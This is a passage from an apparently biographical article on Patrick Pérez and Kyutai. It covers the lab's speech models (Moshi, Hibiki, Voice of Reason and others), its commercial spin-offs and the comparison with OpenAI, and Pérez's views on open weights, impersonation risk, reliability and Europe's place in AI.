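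Kyutai's researchers called Moshi the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. An earlier system, dGSLM, could also listen and speak at once, but it didn't run live and had no text model to draw knowledge from. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey by other researchers, describes Moshi as the first open-source dialogue system of its type to take in and produce speech in real time. Pérez was proud of how quickly his colleagues had built Moshi. He told the Paris hearing that eight people had needed six months, while OpenAI had needed 80 people and two years, though the OpenAI figures were his own account of a competitor.

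Moshi responded quickly, but its conversation was less impressive. Kyutai acknowledged in slides from a talk that Moshi sometimes replied too quickly, stayed silent or missed the point, and Pérez joked at the hearing that the model was the one interrupting. Moshi spoke only English because most online audio and most standard tests were in English.

In Journal du Net's *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (2026), Défossez called Moshi a research prototype that could neither reason through a problem nor use other software. *SpeechGym* (2026) similarly groups Moshi with open speech models not trained for practical tasks, such as checking a misheard number before changing a booking. Still, Défossez said that Nvidia had built its PersonaPlex model on Moshi, and that Qwen and Mistral had drawn on Kyutai's speech synthesis and recognition. Because Kyutai gives its models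 away, this reuse is probably better evidence of its influence than download counts.

### Later models

Pérez co-authored the papers behind several of the 2025 releases. Hibiki, released in February, translates speech while the speaker is still talking. It adapts Moshi's parallel streams, with the original speech in one and the translation in the other. MoshiVis, released in March, lets Moshi discuss a still image. This work brought Pérez back to computer vision.

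A third paper he co-authored, on delayed streams modelling, develops an idea from *Moshi*. Text and sound run in parallel, frame by frame, and the researchers delay one of them. The model predicts the matching text if the sound comes first, which is speech recognition, and predicts the sound if the text comes first, which is speech synthesis. The same design can therefore do both, and it can start before the speech or text it receives is complete. Kyutai lists open releases of a recognition model in June 2025 and a synthesis model in July.

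Kyutai has since widened its range. Pocket TTS (January 2026) is a speech synthesiser small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. Invincible Voice, which went online in February, helps people with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, take part in conversations. MoshiRAG (April 2026) addresses one of Moshi's weaknesses by getting help from a text model with difficult questions while the conversation continues. MIRA (July 2026), a joint project with the company General Intuition, is a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions. According to Kyutai, it was trained on 10,000 hours of the video game Rocket League and can simulate matches for up to four players at 20 frames a second on a single processor.

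Voice of Reason, from September 2026, addresses reasoning. Kyutai started from another laboratory's speech model, GLM-4-Voice-9B, and trained it to solve mathematics problems read aloud, without first turning them into text. After training on about 150,000 worked problems, the model practised by reinforcement learning: it tried out answers, and training made those that an automatic judge accepted more likely. The judge agreed with human assessors 88% of the time. Le Fil IA's *Kyutai lance Voice of Reason, un modèle vocal natif* (2026), a summary written by software, gives these scores on a spoken version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

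| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice-9B, before Kyutai's training | 27.3% |
| STITCH, an earlier method | 58.7% |
| Voice of Reason, best released version | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94.6% |
| Chain of separate programs around a large text model | 95.7% |

The gain is large, but the older approach that Moshi was meant to replace still does better on this test. The specialised training also reduced the model's general knowledge. Kyutai released the weights, so others can build on the model under GLM-4-Voice's licence. Le Fil IA names no authors, and Pérez's part in the work, if any, is unconfirmed.

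### Gradium and KE:SAI

In 2025, several Kyutai researchers started Gradium, which Kyutai calls its first spin-off, to turn the laboratory's speech research into commercial products. Niel, Saadé and Schmidt also backed Gradium, in a €60 million funding round, Paquette (2026) reported in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif*. Kyutai's donors can therefore profit from a company that grew out of research they had funded as a gift, although competitors can use the same published research.

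On 20 May 2026, Kyutai and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen launched KE:SAI, another non-profit, which works on AI for machines that act in the physical world and has offices in Tübingen and Paris. Andreas Geiger, a professor at the University of Tübingen, runs it, and its founding team includes Schölkopf of Kyutai's scientific committee. According to the announcement, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026), a first goal is to openly publish a complete set of software for self-driving cars, the field Pérez worked in until he left Valeo. Kyutai provided the initial funding, so part of its limited endowment now supports a second laboratory.

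### Kyutai Transfer and the comparison with OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, Kyutai quietly set up a commercial subsidiary, Kyutai Transfer. Paquette revealed this on 2 September in L'Informé, a news site in which Niel is a shareholder. The subsidiary's statutes allow it to sell advice, expertise, training and technical help, and to create other projects or buy stakes in them.

Paquette asked whether Kyutai was following OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a commercial company to raise capital. Two days later, Musset (2026) drew the same parallel in *Kyutai, le laboratoire d'IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial* and reported Kyutai's reply that the cases were not comparable. A Kyutai spokeswoman instead likened Transfer to the commercial arms of the Institut Curie, a French cancer research centre, and the Linux Foundation. She said that the income would help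 sustain the research and that Kyutai would continue to publish all its work, including its work for partners. Paquette objected that neither institution had been founded by billionaires.

Transfer was only a partial change of plan. Two years earlier, Pérez had told the Paris hearing that giving away the research did not prevent businesses from growing up around Kyutai. He said they might return some value to the founders and help to keep Kyutai going, but he saw no urgency and didn't want the researchers distracted by commerce. The practical change is still larger than those remarks suggest. When companies asked for help with Moshi in 2024, he told them that the technology was open and they could manage on their own, whereas Transfer can now charge for that help.

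The comparison with OpenAI is a fair warning, but it is too early to say that it describes Kyutai. OpenAI sells access to models that it mostly keeps closed, whereas the services in Transfer's statutes are compatible with publishing everything. Transfer's right to take stakes in other businesses gives it more latitude. If Kyutai starts withholding work it does for paying partners, it will have broken the spokeswoman's promise, and outsiders should be able to notice at least some of the omissions.

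Some commercial uses already involve the donors' companies. Défossez said in June 2026 that Kyutai's speech synthesis was reading out articles from the newspaper *La Provence*, in a project with CMA CGM. He also mentioned discussions about some of Iliad's applications, but said nothing was public yet. *Free révèle travailler sur de nouvelles solutions avec Kyutai (Iliad)* (Raby, 2026) reported on 26 November that Free was developing new products with the laboratory. Free's chief executive, Nicolas Thomas, said announcements might come within weeks or months.

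## Public views on openness, risk and Europe's place in AI

Most of Pérez's recorded statements about AI and society date from 2024. The fullest source is Ville de Paris' *La recherche sur l'IA à Paris* (2024), the transcript of his hearing on 19 September 2024. Councillors, their staff and officials questioned him as the city developed its own AI policy. The transcript is rough in places (it misspells LLaMA and Schmidt), so individual words may be unreliable.

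### Open science

Kyutai promised openness at its founding in November 2023, and Pérez repeated the promise when the laboratory first showed Moshi. Bergen (2024) reported in *French billionaire Xavier Niel is building a ChatGPT competitor* that Pérez promised to make the models and the research behind them open source. Kyutai kept that promise the day before the Paris hearing.

When a councillor at the hearing asked how Europe could stay in the race against the American and Chinese giants, Pérez said in his answer that "la libre diffusion des produits" (the free distribution of the products) was not negotiable. He had just explained that Kyutai doesn't make products, so he presumably meant the results of its research. He said competition among the American technology companies had led their laboratories to publish less and share less code, which some researchers found unacceptable. He described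 people who no longer wanted to work among 3,000 researchers, with a lot of office politics and less and less freedom to publish. Some of them founded companies or laboratories, or went back to public research.

This comes from someone who was recruiting the people who left, and it can't show how many stayed or how much pay and ambition mattered. But all six of Kyutai's founding researchers had worked for American technology companies, so he was well placed to hear the complaint. His co-founder Alexandre Défossez was milder in *Episode #298* of the podcast Practical AI, saying that open source was perhaps "suffering a bit" from competition between the major laboratories.

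Around Kyutai's first anniversary, Pérez argued at ai-PULSE, a conference in Paris, that AI had become "way too important" to be developed and operated only "behind closed doors", according to French Tech Journal's *ai-Pulse 2024* (2024). This position is compatible with some companies keeping their models closed, as long as others don't.

Pérez also accepted that he could not choose who benefits from open models. Media companies had pointed out to him that everyone would benefit, including China and the United States. "Yes, but that's what open source is!" he told the Ville de Paris hearing. America's Nvidia and China's Qwen were indeed among those that later reused Kyutai's speech models.

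His position seems to have stayed the same from 2023 to the end of 2024. The 2026 assurances come from others at Kyutai, such as the spokeswoman Paquette quoted about its commercial subsidiary.

### The objection to open weights

Publishing a model's weights, the parameters set by training, is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request, close an abusive account or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no such control over their copies. A licence may forbid misuse, but it won't stop someone prepared to commit fraud. Users can also retrain the model to remove safeguards its developer built in.

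The obvious misuse of speech technology is impersonation. At the Moshi demonstration in July 2024, Kyutai's engineers took a few sentences from an interview with Xavier Niel, one of the donors, and had their software deliver a short speech about AI in his voice that he had never given. Filloux judged the imitation perfect and described Niel, in the front row, as beaming. The demonstration showed what the laboratory's technology could do at the time, but not that anyone who later downloaded Moshi could do the same.

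Pérez raised this danger himself at the Paris hearing, where he said that generated text, images and video can be impossible to distinguish from the real thing and gave identity theft as an example. He described it as a risk of large models in general. He did not connect it to open release, and nobody at the hearing asked him to.

Hervé Jégou, Kyutai's chief science officer, came closest to replying at the July demonstration. Bergen reported that Jégou addressed safety concerns briefly and said Kyutai would use indexing and watermarking to identify and track audio generated by its AI. Indexing generally means keeping a record of generated clips to compare with a suspect recording, while watermarking hides a signal in the sound. Both make sense for a service that Kyutai runs itself, but they are much weaker once the weights are public, because people who run their own copy do not have to report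 their clips to an index and can delete a watermarking step that sits outside the model. Even a watermark that survived would only help to trace a fake after someone had made it.

In its July 2024 press release, Kyutai also promoted Moshi's ability to be installed locally and so "run safely on an unconnected device". Running offline is good for the user's privacy, but it also means that nobody else can notice if the user is using Moshi to deceive someone.

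In 2018, Pérez was on the *Deep Video Portraits* team, which had no plans to release its face-editing software. It is unclear why openness later seemed right for voices when it had not for faces, or how much he shaped either decision. The projects' different teams and purposes may fully explain the difference.

How much the objection matters depends on what the model can do. A small speech model can help a fraudster, which is serious but limited. Kyutai now states on its home page that its mission is to "build and democratize artificial general intelligence through open science". That is Kyutai's wording and not necessarily Pérez's, and its specialised models are far from artificial general intelligence. If Kyutai ever came close, being unable to recall a release would be a far bigger problem than it was with Moshi.

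### Unreliable answers, energy and dependence

Pérez spent more of his opening talk at the hearing on reliability than on misuse. Large models can do a great many things, he said, and this versatility makes them less reliable. He pointed out that people complain when a model hallucinates, meaning that it makes things up, although at other times they ask it to do just that. A poem about Paris is a kind of hallucination, since the model has to invent it. Models also use an element of chance to vary their output, so a user who asks the same question twice can get two contradictory answers. At least one must then be wrong. (Two matching answers would prove less, because a model can repeat a mistake.)

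Pérez had already worked on this problem at Valeo, where he studied how to predict when a neural network's answer was likely to be wrong. Kyutai's founding post also listed reliability among the qualities the lab wanted in its models. At the hearing he described a research aim but did not offer a solution.

He also said in September 2024 that these models have no real understanding of what they do, "but they work". Models have become far more capable since. By late 2026 they could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some famous open problems in mathematics. If understanding means being able to apply ideas correctly to a new problem, his claim is much harder to defend now than in 2024. If it requires something more, such as conscious experience or direct contact with the world, no proof or program a model produces would settle the matter.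 Pérez didn't define the word. His "but they work" suggests he already regarded performance and understanding as separate, in which case he could accept the newer results and still hold the same view.

Pérez also complained that the largest models need very expensive machines that use a lot of energy, and said Kyutai was therefore looking for smaller models that could run on an ordinary computer. It has followed this through in at least some of its work. Pocket TTS, its 2026 speech synthesiser, has 100 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the text model inside Moshi. A small model can still take a lot of computing to train, and Pérez told the same hearing that a laboratory like his needed plenty of it.

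His last worry was dependence on the few companies able to build and moderate very large models. Open weights reduce this dependence, since a user can keep running a downloaded model whatever its developer later decides. He separately raised the shortage of companies that can supply the machines, which open weights do not address.

### Regulation and catastrophic risk

The Ville de Paris transcript contains nothing about alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), humans losing control of AI, or extinction. The councillors asked about sovereignty, data, education and the city's role, so the omission is weak evidence of what Pérez thinks.

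The Max Planck Institute for Informatics website has an undated abstract for a talk Pérez gave while running Kyutai. It lists safety and interpretability among the key challenges of modern AI, along with scalability, efficiency and reliability. The talk was about visual models, with examples from content creation to autonomous driving, so "safety" here probably means preventing errors such as a car misreading the road.

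He has said equally little about regulation. At the hearing, he mentioned the EU's AI Act only to note that it uses the term "general purpose" for large models. He also said the regulatory situation in Europe was complicated, but not whether the rules were too strict or too weak. A search found no statement of his views on the Act itself.

Pérez's remarks at the 2024 hearing may not be his most recent on these subjects. France's parliamentary office for science and technology, OPECST, held a public hearing on the direction of AI, which its *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026) dates to 2 April 2026. The programme, *Où va l'IA ?*, lists Pérez, still chief executive of Kyutai, in the opening session on recent progress and where AI might go next.

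### Can Europe catch up?

At the Paris hearing, Émile Meunier, a Green councillor, said he felt France was already a "digital colony" and asked how eight people could compete with American armies. Pérez conceded much of this, saying that Europe had lost the battle over platforms and social networks. He said the giants that won it were among the best placed to advance AI because they had money, machines and data.

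He took some hope from how often newcomers overtake incumbents. OpenAI, which he described as a small non-profit laboratory from nowhere, had shaken Google within a few years, partly with technology that Google had invented. At Valeo he had watched established companies laugh at Tesla before it transformed the car industry.

Both examples are American companies that raised enormous sums from investors. They show that a dominant company can lose its lead, but they are less encouraging about the prospects of a European laboratory that relies on donations and gives its work away. Pérez said Europe needed political will and investment as well as talent, citing Mario Draghi's report on its loss of economic momentum. He did not mind Paris start-ups taking American or Middle Eastern money, but thought it would be hard to keep them in Paris afterwards.

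For Europe to have AI of its own, he said, three things were crucial: computing power, talent and data.

Pérez said that few companies could supply the machines needed for computing power, even to customers with money. Scaleway, Kyutai's supplier, had told him that building a data centre in France involved many obstacles. He didn't want data centres everywhere because of their environmental impact. He considered the public supercomputer Jean Zay indispensable for universities, and he told the city that academic laboratories needed its help more than Kyutai did.

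He was most confident about talent. When asked whether his team's time at American companies showed that French training was useless, he replied that all six founders had studied in France and that most had worked for the Americans without leaving the country. He credited Facebook's Paris laboratory with training people who later founded the French AI company Mistral or joined laboratories like his own. He thought movement between public and private research was healthy and said he had done it three times. He was probably counting moves in both directions, since his career up to then included two from Inria into industry and one back. He did worry about schools, where he said standards in mathematics were falling fast and the gap between girls and boys was unacceptable.

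Keeping such people also means indulging them a little. Pérez called them "a bit like divas", and when Meunier mentioned tens of thousands of empty square metres at the Porte de la Chapelle, on the northern edge of Paris, Pérez replied that an office in the centre was also non-negotiable.

He discussed the need for data at greatest length. Setting copyright questions aside, he said that training data determines what a model grasps of the world, and that most of it comes from an internet that is heavily English-speaking, even North American. He was hopeful about the later stages of training, which use much less data of much higher quality. European broadcasters and publishers own a good deal of such data, and he had spent six months talking to them. He was due to meet INA, which keeps France's broadcasting archives but does not own them, the day after the hearing.

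Pérez found the media companies wary. They had been losing business to internet platforms for twenty years and did not intend to be fooled again. He hoped they would be more receptive to a non-profit, and thought it would be a pity if European laboratories had no access to media content while publishers in Spain and the United States were signing contracts with OpenAI.

Openness makes this bargain harder, because a model that everyone can download gives a publisher no advantage over its rivals. Pérez therefore offered media groups versions of a model for their own internal use. That is a sensible trade, but it is hard to reconcile with sharing everything unless Kyutai publishes those versions too. The talks made some progress. French Tech Journal reported later in 2024 that the laboratory was partnering with European media groups to obtain speech and text in several languages, starting with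 French. For many other languages, Pérez expected to publish the recipe and let others adapt Moshi.

Kyutai's results are available to everyone, which raises the question of what Europe gains by funding them. According to Pérez, Eric Schmidt, an American, gave money because he thought AI should also be present in Europe for geopolitical reasons. The French donors were supporting an ecosystem in which they had other investments, and they could talk directly to the researchers, though they had no privileged access to the results. Défossez told Journal du Net in 2026 that Kyutai's most lasting effect would probably be the people it trains. Pérez described a similar effect at Facebook's Paris laboratory, whose alumni stayed and built other things. When Kyutai helped launch the KE:SAI laboratory in May 2026, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen announcement quoted Cem Özdemir, the head of Baden-Württemberg's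 government, on "achieving Europe's digital sovereignty".
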